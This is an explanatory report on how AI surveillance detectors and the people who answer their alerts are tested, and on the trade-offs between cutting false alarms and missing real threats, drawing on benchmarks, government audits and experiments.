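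The 90% target makes the detectors look worse than they might be in use. An intruder in view for ten seconds appears in 100 frames, and a system may need to flag only a few of them to raise an alert. A site could therefore choose a higher threshold, which would flag fewer harmless frames.

The detectors were also deliberately simple. They shrank each picture to 224 pixels across, encoded it as a whole and ignored movement, so the background probably had a large influence on the score. Rashidi tried a second way of comparing frames on three of the sets and got almost the same drop, from 0.704 to 0.497, but this method used the same encoders. The detectors got no footage from the new location, whereas an installer could record a few ordinary days there first. Rashidi suggests testing detectors adapted in this way, as well as detectors trained for the task.

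Rashidi also concludes that the strongest encoder transfers worst, but the evidence is weak. All four encoders scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on unfamiliar footage, so DINOv2 had the largest drop mainly because it started from the highest score.

The audit shows that a good score on familiar footage is no evidence of how a detector will work on a new camera, but it doesn't show that every detector will do as badly. Abdulaziz and Bondarev compared 16 detectors that had been trained on examples of crimes and accidents. The test videos were not among the training videos, yet even the lowest within-video score, 0.68, was well above chance. However, the training and test videos came from the same collection, which makes this an easier test than using videos from a different collection.

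Three of those detectors use CLIP, a vision-language model that learned to match pictures with text. Their pooled AUCs were good, at 0.88 to 0.89, but their within-video AUCs were 0.68 to 0.73, toward the bottom of the range. In these systems CLIP only encodes the frames, and a larger model that can reason about a whole clip might do better.

Tests of larger models can have the same weakness as other frame-based tests. Rashvand and colleagues note that researchers often ask these models for a yes-or-no answer about a clip as short as one second. A camera produces 3,600 one-second clips an hour, so a model that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless clips would flag 36 an hour, or 864 a day, before any flagged clips are grouped.

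### The British i-LIDS scheme

Official test schemes score alerts in a way closer to what a guard needs. The British government created i-LIDS, the Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems, to help decide which products to recommend for government sites and critical infrastructure.

The Home Office's *i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) describes separate tests for abandoned bags, parked vehicles, doorways and the strip of ground between two security fences. Each test had three sets of footage, most about 24 hours long. Developers could obtain two sets, and the testers kept the third secret. In the fence footage, people crawled, rolled or carried a ladder across the strip. The possible causes of false alarms included rabbits, foxes, bats, insects on the camera and shadows through the fence.

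A system had ten seconds from the start of an event to raise an alarm. Any later alarm counted as false, though several false alarms within five seconds counted as one. The testers ignored the first five minutes of each sequence, which gave the software time to adjust to the scene. They then combined the hit rate r and the precision p into one score:

F = (α + 1) × r × p / (r + α × p)

The number α sets how much the hit rate matters compared with precision. For the fence test, α was 0.65 when an operator had to respond to alarms as they happened and 75 when the system only selected what to record for later viewing. The table applies both values to two invented systems.

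| System | Hit rate | Precision | Score for live alerts | Score for recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More hits, more false alarms | 95% | 50% | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Fewer hits, fewer false alarms | 80% | 95% | 0.88 | 0.80 |

When a person had to answer the alarms, the scheme favored the system with fewer false alarms, even though it missed four times as many intruders. Developers had to report a score of at least 0.7 from their own tests before they could apply. The Home Office kept the pass mark secret and said only that it was considerably higher.

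Precision in a test with staged intrusions is much higher than a site can expect, because actors stage far more intrusions than a real site has. Suppose 24 hours of test footage contained 100 intrusions, and a system caught 95 of them and raised five false alarms. Its precision would be 95%. At a real fence with one intruder a year, the same system would raise about 1,800 false alarms annually, and only about one alert in 1,900 would be real.

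A day of footage is too short to measure a low false alarm rate. A system that raises no false alarms in 24 hours could still average up to about three a day.

The i-LIDS scheme no longer exists. The UK government stopped distributing the footage at the end of November 2014, according to its withdrawn guidance, *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*, although BRE, a British testing organization, continued to offer evaluations. BRE Group's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme* now carries a notice that the program has shut down. The notice says NPSA, the government's protective security agency, would consult on a replacement until April 2025, but it names no replacement. A buyer offered an i-LIDS-approved product should ask when it passed and how much the software has changed since.

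### NIST's activity tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a series of tests called Activities in Extended Video, or ActEV. Most of the footage comes from a training center where more than 100 actors performed everyday activities in front of 38 cameras, indoors and outdoors, by day and night.

In the 2020 round, ten teams sent in software and NIST ran it on 140 hours of video that the teams never saw. Godil, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *2020 Sequestered Data Evaluation for Known Activities in Extended Video*, explain that NIST measured false alarms by how long they lasted:

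time-based false alarm rate = total duration of false detections / duration of footage without the activity

The main score was the average miss rate as the time-based false alarm rate went from 0 to 0.2. At 0.2, false detections of an activity could fill 12 minutes of every hour in which it didn't happen. The best team's average miss rate across the 37 activities was 36.5%. Stealing an object and abandoning a package, which both matter a great deal in security, were among the hardest activities to detect, and each had a miss rate of about 84% averaged over the teams.

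Measuring the total duration of false alarms prevents a flickering detector from looking much worse than a steady one. But it doesn't give the number of alerts, since 12 minutes of false alarms could be one long alert or 720 one-second alerts.

The following year's test addressed the problem of unfamiliar locations with separate rankings for places the developers knew and places they didn't, as described in *ActEV 2021 Sequestered Data Leaderboard (SDL) Evaluation Plan* (Lee, Fiscus and colleagues, 2021). It also included surprise activities, for which the software got a written description and at least one example clip, and had up to ten hours to train itself before the test. A detection needed to overlap with the real activity by only one second, or by half the activity if the activity was shorter than a second. This rule would accept the three-second alert that fails the 20% overlap test.

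More recent rounds count false alarms. NIST's *TREC'24 ActEV Self-Reported Leaderboard (SRL) Challenge* ranks systems by the share of activities they miss when they raise 0.1 false alarms a minute. *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023) explains that NIST measures false alarms per minute of video because there is no way to count the times an activity didn't happen.

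This is the kind of score a site needs, but the limit allows many false alarms. At 0.1 a minute, one camera would raise 144 a day and 100 cameras would raise 14,400. The aged care trial in South Australia raised 12,000 alerts in a year, and a single camera at NIST's limit would exceed that in 84 days. A site would need to know the detector's miss rate at a much stricter limit, where it could be far higher.

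The recent rounds are weaker tests in other ways. Teams download the footage, run their software themselves and send in the results. The rules forbid them to watch the videos, but NIST can't easily check whether they do. The test set has stayed the same since 2022, so developers have had several chances to tune their systems to it. The list of activities has also shrunk from 37 to 20 and no longer includes theft or abandoned packages.

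The latest round listed on the challenge page was in 2024, and NIST has stopped updating an older overview, *Activities Extended Video*. Neither the 2020 nor the 2024 activity list includes guns, fights or falls, so a good ActEV score is weak evidence of how well a detector handles the alerts that matter most to schools and care homes.

### The IEC standard

The IEC 62676 series is the international set of standards for video surveillance. Its 2026 standard divides capabilities into core and complex, giving buyers a common vocabulary. Buyers should use it to ask for a separate result for each capability, because a system that reliably tells people from vehicles may still mistake a kneeling carer for a resident who has fallen.

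To judge how often a product raises false alarms, a buyer needs its hit rate and false alarm rate at the same threshold and a description of the test footage, not just the series name.

### Gun detection

The companies that sell gun detection mostly publish counts of alerts and customers. Omnilert told Undark that its software was in more than 600 schools across 50 districts, which doesn't measure how well it works. ZeroEyes said that the more than 1,000 guns it had identified included fake ones. Readers can't calculate a hit rate from this total, or from any count of alerts alone.

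Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the limits of visual gun detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that how well they work in the real world is still unknown. According to the paper, there is little or no evidence that AI systems prevent shootings in places like schools. Prevention is much harder to show than detection, because shootings are rare and nobody can know what would have happened without the alert.

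Academic tests of other detectors, such as Dumitru and Spînu's, don't fill this gap, because Omnilert's and ZeroEyes' products may perform quite differently.

In a 2024 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission barred Evolv, the maker of the scanners used in Utica, from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts. The settlement doesn't cover the makers of camera software, but they have reason to expect similar scrutiny if they advertise an accuracy they can't support.

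An independent test of a gun detector would need to measure both its hit rate and its false alarms. For the hit rate, people would carry replica guns past a site's own cameras at different distances and in different light. The testers would also run the software on ordinary days and count all its alerts before human reviewers removed the false ones.

Small samples give imprecise estimates of both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. If the software found 27 of 30 replicas, its true hit rate could be from about 73% to 98%. If one camera ran for 100 days without a false alarm, the true rate could still be three per 100 camera-days, which would be 210 a day across Baltimore County's 7,000 cameras. Running the software on all 7,000 cameras for a single day would give a much more precise estimate of the false alarm rate, though only for that day's weather and activities.

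## How operators and the whole alert chain are tested

A detector can pass its test even if nobody at the site responds to its alerts. At Y-12, a review that covered only the alarms gave a good result two months before the guards' response failed. Federal managers had also rated the guards highly. According to the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, those ratings came from quarterly reports based on the contractors' self-assessments.

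To find out whether a site would respond to a threat, testers have to measure what people do after an alert, and they usually have to stage the threat.

### Measuring the response

Four measures cover most of what happens between a threat and the response.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts assessed | Alerts whose pictures someone examined in time, divided by all alerts |
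| Time to assess | Time from the alert to the reviewer's decision |
| Share of threats answered | Real or staged threats that got a response in time, divided by all such threats |
| Change over a shift | Share of staged threats recognized early in a shift, minus the share recognized late in it |

The share of threats answered is calculated over all threats, including those the detector missed, so it directly measures the combined effect of the hit rate and the response rate. A site should report the median and slowest assessment times as well as the average. If reviewers take 30 seconds on each of 95 alerts and an hour on each of five others, the average is about three and a half minutes, which is not close to the time spent on any of the alerts.

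Computer security centers have a similar problem, and Ndichu and colleagues give formal definitions for it:

uninvestigated rate = alerts with no decision / all alerts

false positive rate = harmless alerts that the analyst calls malicious / all harmless alerts

loss of decision quality = Q(0) − Q(t)

Here Q(t) is the analyst's accuracy after t hours of a shift. In this account, alert fatigue exists when at least one of these quantities exceeds a limit suited to the site. An untrained new reviewer could exceed the second limit on the first morning, so a high value doesn't prove that repeated alerts caused the problem.

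The uninvestigated rate is the easiest measure to apply to cameras because it is the share of alerts that nobody assessed. But a camera site has to define strictly what counts as a decision, because otherwise an operator who clears 50 alerts with one click will have recorded 50 decisions without looking at a picture.

The false positive rate in these definitions measures the analyst's errors, not the detector's. For cameras, the equivalent is the share of false alarms that the reviewer forwards. Omnilert's reviewers forwarded a false alarm at Kenwood.

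Loss of decision quality is a poor measure for alert review if Q is overall accuracy. At the example site, where one alert in 1,100 is real, a reviewer who dismissed every alert would be 99.9% accurate throughout the shift, so the measure would show no loss. The share of staged threats that the reviewer recognizes is a better choice for Q, but it requires many tests. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 70%, a site would need about 60 staged threats early in shifts and another 60 late in them.

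None of the three definitions separately counts real alerts that the analyst wrongly dismisses. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose measures for alert systems on submarines, including this miss rate and the time to a decision. They have not yet tested their proposal.

### Unannounced drills

Sandia National Laboratories' *Gathering Performance Data* (2010), a set of training slides, distinguishes quick checks that equipment still works from tests of the whole system. A quick check might cover a quarter of a fence on each shift. A whole-system test might check that an alarm goes off, reaches the control room and is assessed, or measure how long guards take to reach a particular target.

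Guards often fail unannounced tests. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, sent investigators into 14 federal buildings carrying a bag that held a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife. Guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests, according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025). The agency that oversees the guards ran nearly 500 of its own tests from 2020 through 2023, and guards failed about half of them.

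GAO's *Facility Security* (2026) reports an even worse result from 30 veterans' medical facilities, where staff never detected the investigators' knife. Two of the facilities had metal detectors, but one was not in use. The other alerted, but nobody questioned or searched the investigator who had walked through it. A test of the metal detector alone would have counted this as a success. GAO doesn't say why nobody responded. Staff may have been used to alerts caused by keys and belts, but a single unanswered alert isn't enough to establish the reason.

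These tests involved bag searches and metal detectors, not AI cameras, but they show that testing alone may not improve detection. The agency recorded "human factor" as the reason for failure in more than 80% of the cases GAO reviewed, even when the written account described faulty equipment or a guard who found the item but told nobody. Some guards who missed a bomb then got training on searching sensitive areas of the body. Government Executive (2025) reports that the House of Representatives voted 402 to 0 for a bill that would standardize how the agency collects and analyzes test results and require retraining for guards who fail.

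Drills also lose their value if staff know what is coming. In June 2003, Y-12 staged an attack to get realistic data for its security plan, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). Shortly before the test, two members of the guard force saw computer simulations of all four scenarios. POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New* quotes the inspectors' finding that guards had also received information before earlier tests, including which wall the attackers would choose and whether they would create a diversion.

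Test materials were compromised again a month after the 2012 break-in, during the inspection that followed it. *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), an inspector general's report, concerns a written test for the guards. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that someone found a copy in a patrol vehicle the day before the guards were due to take the test, and that many employees had received the questions and answers. Investigators found no evidence of an intent to cheat but doubted some of the testimony.

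Even without a leak, guards can learn to recognize a test. Since 2022, every region of the federal guard program has used test items from a standard kit, which makes results easier to compare but may also make the items familiar to guards.

Staging a gun at a school could also bring armed police who believe it is real. Sandia's slides call for approval from the response force, coordination with local police and a trusted person who controls the test. At a school, that person could intercept the call before it reached a dispatcher. The drill would then test the cameras, software and reviewers. The school could rehearse the police response separately, with everyone informed.

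### Threat images in airport X-rays

Airports test screeners much more often through threat image projection, in which software superimposes a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife on the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software had added one. If it had, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 work by Broadbent that discusses people who monitor radar.

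The method has two purposes. It measures performance, and it makes threats less rare, which should reduce the prevalence effect.

There is fairly good evidence that threat image projection measures screeners' performance. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million added images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the added images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% hit rate to about 85%.

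Judging one person's performance takes many images because some images are much harder than others. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener, and reaching that level took 214 images on average. If software added threats to 3% of the pictures at a camera site with ten alerts a day, a single reviewer who saw every alert would need about two years to see 214 added threats.

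It is less clear whether adding images makes screeners better at finding real threats. Scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images too often. Screeners also found more of the added threats than of the real ones.

One reason may be that some added images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 added images to 83 professional screeners. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. Without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The detection rate fell much more, by about ten percentage points, when the researchers left out images of bags with little in them, and a real attacker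 would probably choose a cluttered bag.

The usual score also ignores false alarms, so a screener who called every bag dangerous would be credited with finding every added threat. Some systems avoid this problem by showing complete stored images of bags, some with threats and some without.

### Adding threats to camera pictures

Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007), in *Threat image projection in CCTV*, proposed testing operators by inserting images of threats into live security video at random during a normal shift. This would give managers a better idea of everyday performance than earlier British government tests, which used recorded footage and operators who knew about the test and so probably concentrated harder.

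*CCTV*, a paper in *Security Journal*, describes an experiment that found no clear benefit from adding images to the video people were monitoring. Seventy-three people watched 90 minutes of video from an industrial plant. One group saw no added images, another saw generic ones, and a third saw images related to the events they were looking for. The groups that saw added images showed signs of better alertness, but the differences were not statistically significant. With about 24 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The participants also watched continuous video, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers who see only alerts.

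Adding staged threats to test reviewers should be easier when they see only still pictures or short clips. A site could film an actor with a replica gun on its own cameras and later put the clip among the ordinary alerts. The clip would have to match the current weather and time of day, and a reviewer who could switch to the live camera would notice that nobody was there. The site should also add harmless clips, so that a reviewer who forwards everything doesn't get a perfect score.

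The software must reveal that an image was a test as soon as the reviewer has judged it, and block the alert from going any further. Otherwise a staged picture could bring police to a school, as the canceled alert did at Kenwood. Reviewers also need a firm rule to treat any gun as real unless the software has identified it as a test.

Added clips test only the reviewer. They can't show whether the detector would have flagged the actor or whether a guard would have arrived, so a site still needs some drills.

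### How many staged threats are enough

If a site answers 29 staged threats in a row, and the tests are independent, its response rate is above 90% with 95% confidence. A site that answers each threat with probability p has a pⁿ chance of answering n in a row. If p is 0.9, that chance is 5.2% for 28 tests and 4.7% for 29, so 29 is the smallest number of tests that brings it below 5%.

| Response rate to show | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
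|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |

Slides from Sandia National Laboratories give 45 instead of 46, which falls just short of 95% confidence. Sandia explains in later notes that 30 passes in 30 tests support a figure of 90% mainly because too few tests have been run to prove a higher one.

Even a site that answers 95% of threats would get through all 29 trials only 23% of the time, so one failure doesn't show that its rate is below 90%. If the detector caught 95% of threats and operators answered 95% of its alerts, the combined rate would be just over 90%, and the site would pass about one time in 20. A site with a new system might start by trying to show a rate above 50%, which takes only five straight successes.

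Testers have to set the number of tests and permitted failures in advance, because each retest gives a poor system another chance to pass. One plan in Sandia's slides is supposed to show an 85% detection rate with 85% confidence. A machine passes if it detects all 12 attempts, or if it detects 11 of them and then all nine in a second round. A machine with a true detection rate of exactly 85% would pass this plan 21% of the time, more than the 15% that 85% confidence allows.

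The result also applies only to the conditions tested. Twenty-nine successes on weekday afternoons are weak evidence about Sunday nights, and separate results for day and night require 58 tests. At one test a week, that would take more than a year, and the software and many of the staff might change in that time.

Real threats are too rare to supply this evidence. The example site has one threat every 100 days, so it would take eight years to see 29. A school where a gun came into view once a decade would need 290 years.

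Staged threats can bias the measured response rate because they make threats more common. With one staged threat a week at the example site, about one alert in 74 would show a real or staged threat, compared with one in 1,100 without the tests. Operators might become more alert, which is a benefit while the tests continue. But if a site tested for six months and then stopped, the measured rate would probably be higher than the true rate afterward.

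### A minimum record

A site can calculate all four measures if it keeps a few facts about each alert and each test:

- **Every alert:** the camera, the time, when someone first opened the picture, who decided what and when, and, if anyone went to the scene, when they arrived and what they found.
- **Every staged threat:** what happened, who knew in advance, whether the detector raised an alert, and the exact step at which any failure occurred.
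- **Every change to the system:** new software, new thresholds, paused alerts and broken cameras.

Each alert also needs a category. A US military specification published by the Whole Building Design Guide separates valid alarms, false alarms, nuisance alarms and tests. Without a separate category for tests, staged threats would make the system's precision look better than it is.

Operators should get the list of broken cameras at the start of each shift. Officers at Y-12 often learned that equipment was out of service only when they tried to use it to check an alarm.

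The site should also keep the pictures from dismissed alerts, including any that software dismissed automatically. Conklin and colleagues propose the same for submarines, and would also require people to review a sample of the items that the software handles. At ten alerts a day, a second person could recheck every picture. A busier site would have to take a sample, which will rarely contain a missed threat. If it rechecked a random 8% of dismissed alerts, it would have only an 8% chance of finding any particular gun that a reviewer had overlooked.

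## How false alarms are reduced and what each method costs

Most methods of reducing false alarms discard alerts, so they can also discard alerts about real threats. Others remove the cause of the false alarms, for example by cleaning a lens, or give the system new information, for example from a second kind of sensor.

### Thresholds, masks and persistence rules

Raising the threshold is the quickest method. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* measured its downside in software that uses wearable sensors, rather than cameras, to detect people leaving their beds.

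| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 94% | 4.0 |
| 0.35 | 93% | 2.9 |
| 0.50 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 0.70 | 87% | 0.7 |

Raising the threshold from lowest to highest reduced false alarms by 82% but more than doubled the share of missed events, from 6% to 13%. Even at the highest threshold, the software would raise about 17 false alarms a day per person, although a grouping rule might merge some of them.

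A higher confidence threshold discards the threats that look least like the training examples, such as a half-hidden gun. Filters based on color or size discard other real threats. When Dumitru and Spînu's filters rejected real fires and smoke plumes in still pictures, the color rule was responsible for 54% of the rejections, the confidence threshold for 24% and the size rule for 22%. The size rule rejects any fire that fills less than 0.3% of the picture, so it can miss a fire while it is small and easiest to put out.

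A mask makes the software ignore part of the picture or part of the day. Masking a tree stops all the false alarms from its branches, but also hides an intruder who stays within that area. Suppose half the false alarms at a loading dock come between 6 and 8 a.m. Switching off alerts for those two hours would halve the false alarms but miss one intruder in 12, if intruders arrive evenly around the clock. An intruder who knows the schedule will choose those hours. Ndichu and colleagues describe the same problem in computer security, where overloaded analysts write blanket rules to suppress alerts and leave blind spots that skilled attackers can exploit.

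A narrower mask hides fewer real threats. If it blocks only one repeated detection, much as MegaDetector's tool does, a person walking past a masked statue still triggers an alert. Masks also need an expiry date, or a mask for a tree will remain after the tree is gone.

In Dumitru and Spînu's video tests, requiring an object to persist across frames removed nearly all false alarms. The share of harmless clips with a false fire alarm fell from 69% to 6%, and the share with a false smoke alarm fell from 22% to zero. But the rule can also miss real threats that the detector doesn't recognize steadily. Suppose the rule requires at least seven detections in ten frames, and errors are independent from frame to frame. A clearly visible gun that the detector recognizes in 90% of frames will pass in 99% of ten-frame windows, but a partly hidden gun recognized in 60% of frames will pass in only 38%.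 A threat that stays in view longer has more chances to pass, so the rule mainly misses threats that are both brief and hard to see.

### Calibration and repairs

Calibration means setting up the system with footage from the cameras it will use. An installer can record two ordinary weeks, rank the harmless events by the score the system gave them, and choose the threshold that would have produced only as many false alarms as the staff can check. The installer then has to stage some threats and measure what share of them the system detects at that threshold, because a system that never raised an alert would also have no false alarms.

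A fall detector's false alarm rate can be much higher in a real room than in a laboratory. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) built two conventional detectors using thermal video from a laboratory. Each wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless laboratory clips. In an occupied bedroom, one flagged 11% of harmless clips and the other 19%.

Calibration takes time, and it delayed the South Australian aged care trial. Calibrating for two weeks in June doesn't cover winter fog or early darkness, so a site has to repeat some of the work.

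Adjusting alarm thresholds to local conditions may also make people more likely to respond. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 participants used medical monitors with default thresholds, and another 15 used monitors with thresholds adjusted to the patient's condition. The second group got fewer alarms and answered a significantly larger share of them. However, a higher response rate doesn't show whether the adjusted thresholds missed any emergencies.

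Repairing a faulty sensor can reduce false alarms without causing operators to miss threats, except while the sensor is off for repair. Replacing equipment is less predictable. At Y-12, false alarms rose under the new system.

### Requiring two detectors to agree

Suppose two detectors each have a 90% hit rate and a 1% false positive rate, and their errors are independent. If the system raises an alert only when both flag an event, the hit rate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and the false positive rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%. If it raises an alert when either flags an event, it misses a threat only when both detectors miss it, so the hit rate is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% and the false positive rate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%.

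Requiring agreement therefore cuts false alarms a hundredfold and nearly doubles the misses, from 10% to 19%. For many sites that would be an excellent bargain, but it depends on the errors being independent. Like two human reviewers, two detectors often make the same mistakes, especially if they learned from similar pictures. For two detectors with the same false positive rate F,

chance that both flag a harmless event = F² + ρF(1 − F)

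where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The same formula works for hits, with H in place of F. The last column below assumes one threat for every 10,000 events.

| Rule | Correlation | Hit rate | False positive rate | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | n/a | 90% | 1% | 1 in 112 |
| Both must agree | 0 | 81% | 0.01% | 1 in 2.2 |
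| Both must agree | 0.3 | 84% | 0.31% | 1 in 38 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 99% | 1.99% | 1 in 202 |
| Either is enough | 0.3 | 96% | 1.69% | 1 in 177 |

With a correlation of 0.3, requiring agreement removes about 69% of false alarms instead of 99%.

An extreme case is using the same model twice. Junca and Junca sent 1,001 laboratory clips to a commercial vision-language model twice, and the two sets of answers agreed 96% of the time. The model detected 67% of the falls in the first run. If its errors had been independent, counting a fall when either run reported one would have detected about 89% of them, but it detected only 72%. A second detector helps more if it fails for different reasons than the first, as a floor sensor usually does when paired with a camera.

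Many systems run two detectors in sequence. A fast first stage checks everything, and a slower second stage checks only what the first flagged. The second stage can't recover a threat that the first one missed. In *Cerberus* (2025), the first stage keeps over 95% of suspicious frames along with many normal ones. A vision-language model then describes those frames, and another program compares the descriptions with a set of rules. If the second stage kept 90% of the real threats it received, the whole system would keep about 86% of all real threats.

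*A nurse-centered edge–server wearable system for real-time monitoring of occupational stress* gives an example from outside security. Its two-stage system raised 1.88 false alerts an hour, compared with 9.68 for a single model. Both detected only 14 of 24 events, so there was no measured loss in detection, but 24 events are too few to rule out a difference between the systems.

### Vision-language models as the second check

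A vision-language model can remove most false alarms or keep most real threats, but few tests show one doing both. *VESSI* tested four models with yes-or-no questions about single frames, such as whether a frame showed fighting. It compared their answers with the researchers' judgments of 5,909 frames from crime videos, and also ran the models on 50 videos of ordinary activity.

| Model | Crime frames flagged | Harmless frames flagged in crime videos | Frames flagged in ordinary videos |
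|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 0.07% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 17% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 42% |

Choosing among these models, like choosing a threshold, means balancing false alarms against missed threats. Qwen2.5-VL would remove nearly all false alarms from ordinary footage, but it also rejected three-quarters of the frames that showed a crime. It would miss a smaller share of whole incidents, because a robbery lasts for many frames and the model flagged at least one frame in 67% of the crime videos. All four models have only about 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

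Junca and Junca tested a more powerful model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the bedroom where their conventional detectors had done badly. A simple program picked out clips with sudden sound or movement, and the model classified each one as a fall or not. They tested the model with and without an instruction stating that a person who goes out of view has not fallen.

| Detector | Laboratory falls detected | Visible falls detected at home | False alarms per day at home |
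|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 100% | 6 of 9 | 14.2 |
| Hand-written rule | 94% | 7 of 9 | 23.9 |
| Gemini with the sentence | 69% | 4 of 9 | 0 |
| Gemini without the sentence | 83% | 9 of 9 | 0 (smaller sample) |

The sentence was meant to stop the model from guessing when somebody dropped behind the bed. The model applied it too literally and rejected falls in which the person landed at the edge of the picture. Without the sentence, it also detected 13 of 15 falls that ended out of view, but it classified both deliberate lie-downs as falls. Like a threshold, a line of text can therefore reduce false alarms while causing the model to miss real falls, and a site has to test it on each camera.

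These results are promising but come from one room, where the researchers tested their own company's prototype on falls they staged themselves. Since only nine falls were visible, detecting four of them means the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. Having no false alarms in 76 hours is compatible with a rate of up to 1.2 a day.

Checking took more than 21 seconds for half of the home clips and more than 74 seconds for one in ten, and for part of the study the service took minutes or didn't respond. A site that uses such a model should forward an alert unchecked if no response arrives within a set time. At the measured rate of about five clips an hour, checking would cost a little over $1 per camera per day, or roughly $8,000 a day for a network of 7,000 cameras.

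### Changing what the operator sees

Attaching a picture to an alert is probably the most useful change. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could check an alarm in about eight seconds. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, no student ignored nearly all of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. But checking took time from their other work. In the groups where at most half the alarms were true, students completed an average of 61 orders, compared with 75 in the experiment without checking. When the researchers added a third task, three of the 12 students with the least reliable alarms ignored more than 90% of them. The check in these experiments always showed whether an alarm was true, so it was more reliable than a blurred picture of somebody's hand.

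It may help to show operators the camera image before adding the software's detection box. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, had untrained people search mammograms, a tenth of which contained a cancer. They missed fewer cancers when the computer's marks appeared only after they had searched, and they raised no more false alarms. Making the marks optional worked less well, because people asked for them in only 34% of trials.

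Graded alerts show how likely a threat is, for example with a red "alarm" and a yellow "warning". Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested these alerts in 1988 with people who did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers. They concluded that graded alerts can help people divide their attention and don't necessarily add to their workload, but the study had only four participants.

Manzey and colleagues cite a later experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey that supports the idea. When participants couldn't check whether alerts were real, those with a simple alarm responded to about two-thirds of the alerts. Those with graded alerts responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings. The cry-wolf effect remained, but mainly for the warnings, which were the alerts least likely to be real.

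Adding more alarm levels has a similar result. In *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (2020), ten of 14 students with a four-level system ignored most of the lowest-level warnings. Before adding a low-level warning, a site should work out how many threats would fall into it. If the example detector from earlier sent warnings at its 100-a-day threshold and alarms at its one-a-day threshold, the warnings would include 18% of all threats, but only one warning in 55,000 would be real. Operators would have good reason to ignore the warnings, but they would miss those threats if they did.

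Other experiments are less favorable to graded alerts. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 graduate students search X-ray images of bags with help from software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Simple and graded alerts gave similar results at the two lower levels. At 90%, the students did worse with graded alerts, and their sensitivity (a d′ of 1.87) was lower than the software's (2.56). There were only six students at each level, so the result needs repeating. In a dissertation on cockpit alerts, Colcombe found that grading did not offset the harm that a low alert threshold did to people's other tasks.

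Grouping repeated alerts reduces interruptions without changing the detector. Dumitru and Spînu's system groups alarms by camera, type of event and subject, then blocks repeats for a set time. Because it groups by subject, a knife and a pistol on the same camera produce two alarms. A cruder rule that allowed one "person" alert every five minutes could hide an intruder who arrived two minutes after a cleaner. Adding new pictures to the existing alert would reduce this risk, as long as the operator looks at the alert again.

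Telling operators the actual false alarm rate costs almost nothing, but it probably won't solve the problem alone. In an experiment by Knocton and colleagues, telling people the rate did not make them significantly better at finding mines. Many of the students Manzey and colleagues tested ignored alarms they couldn't check, even though they knew the error rates. An operator who learns that one alert in 1,100 is real may stop opening the pictures unless the site also explains why every one matters.

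### Claims of large reductions

A claim that a product removes 90% of false alarms means little without the hit rate. The example detector can remove that many just by raising its threshold, but this lowers its hit rate by 7 to 17 percentage points, depending on the starting threshold.

The reported reduction in false alarms also depends on the baseline. Dumitru and Spînu's persistence rule reduced false alarms by 92% compared with a system that raised an alarm whenever a single frame looked like fire or smoke. Most products already combine several frames, so a buyer replacing one of them should expect a smaller improvement. A vendor could also report far fewer false alarms by grouping repeated alarms, even though the software would still make the same mistakes.

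*VESSI* reports cutting review time by more than 85%, but this figure compares the computer's processing time with the length of the video. It doesn't include the time a person spends reviewing the flagged frames. By the same measure, InstructBLIP saved 91% of the time, even though it flagged most of the frames in the crime videos and would have left a person with nearly everything to watch.

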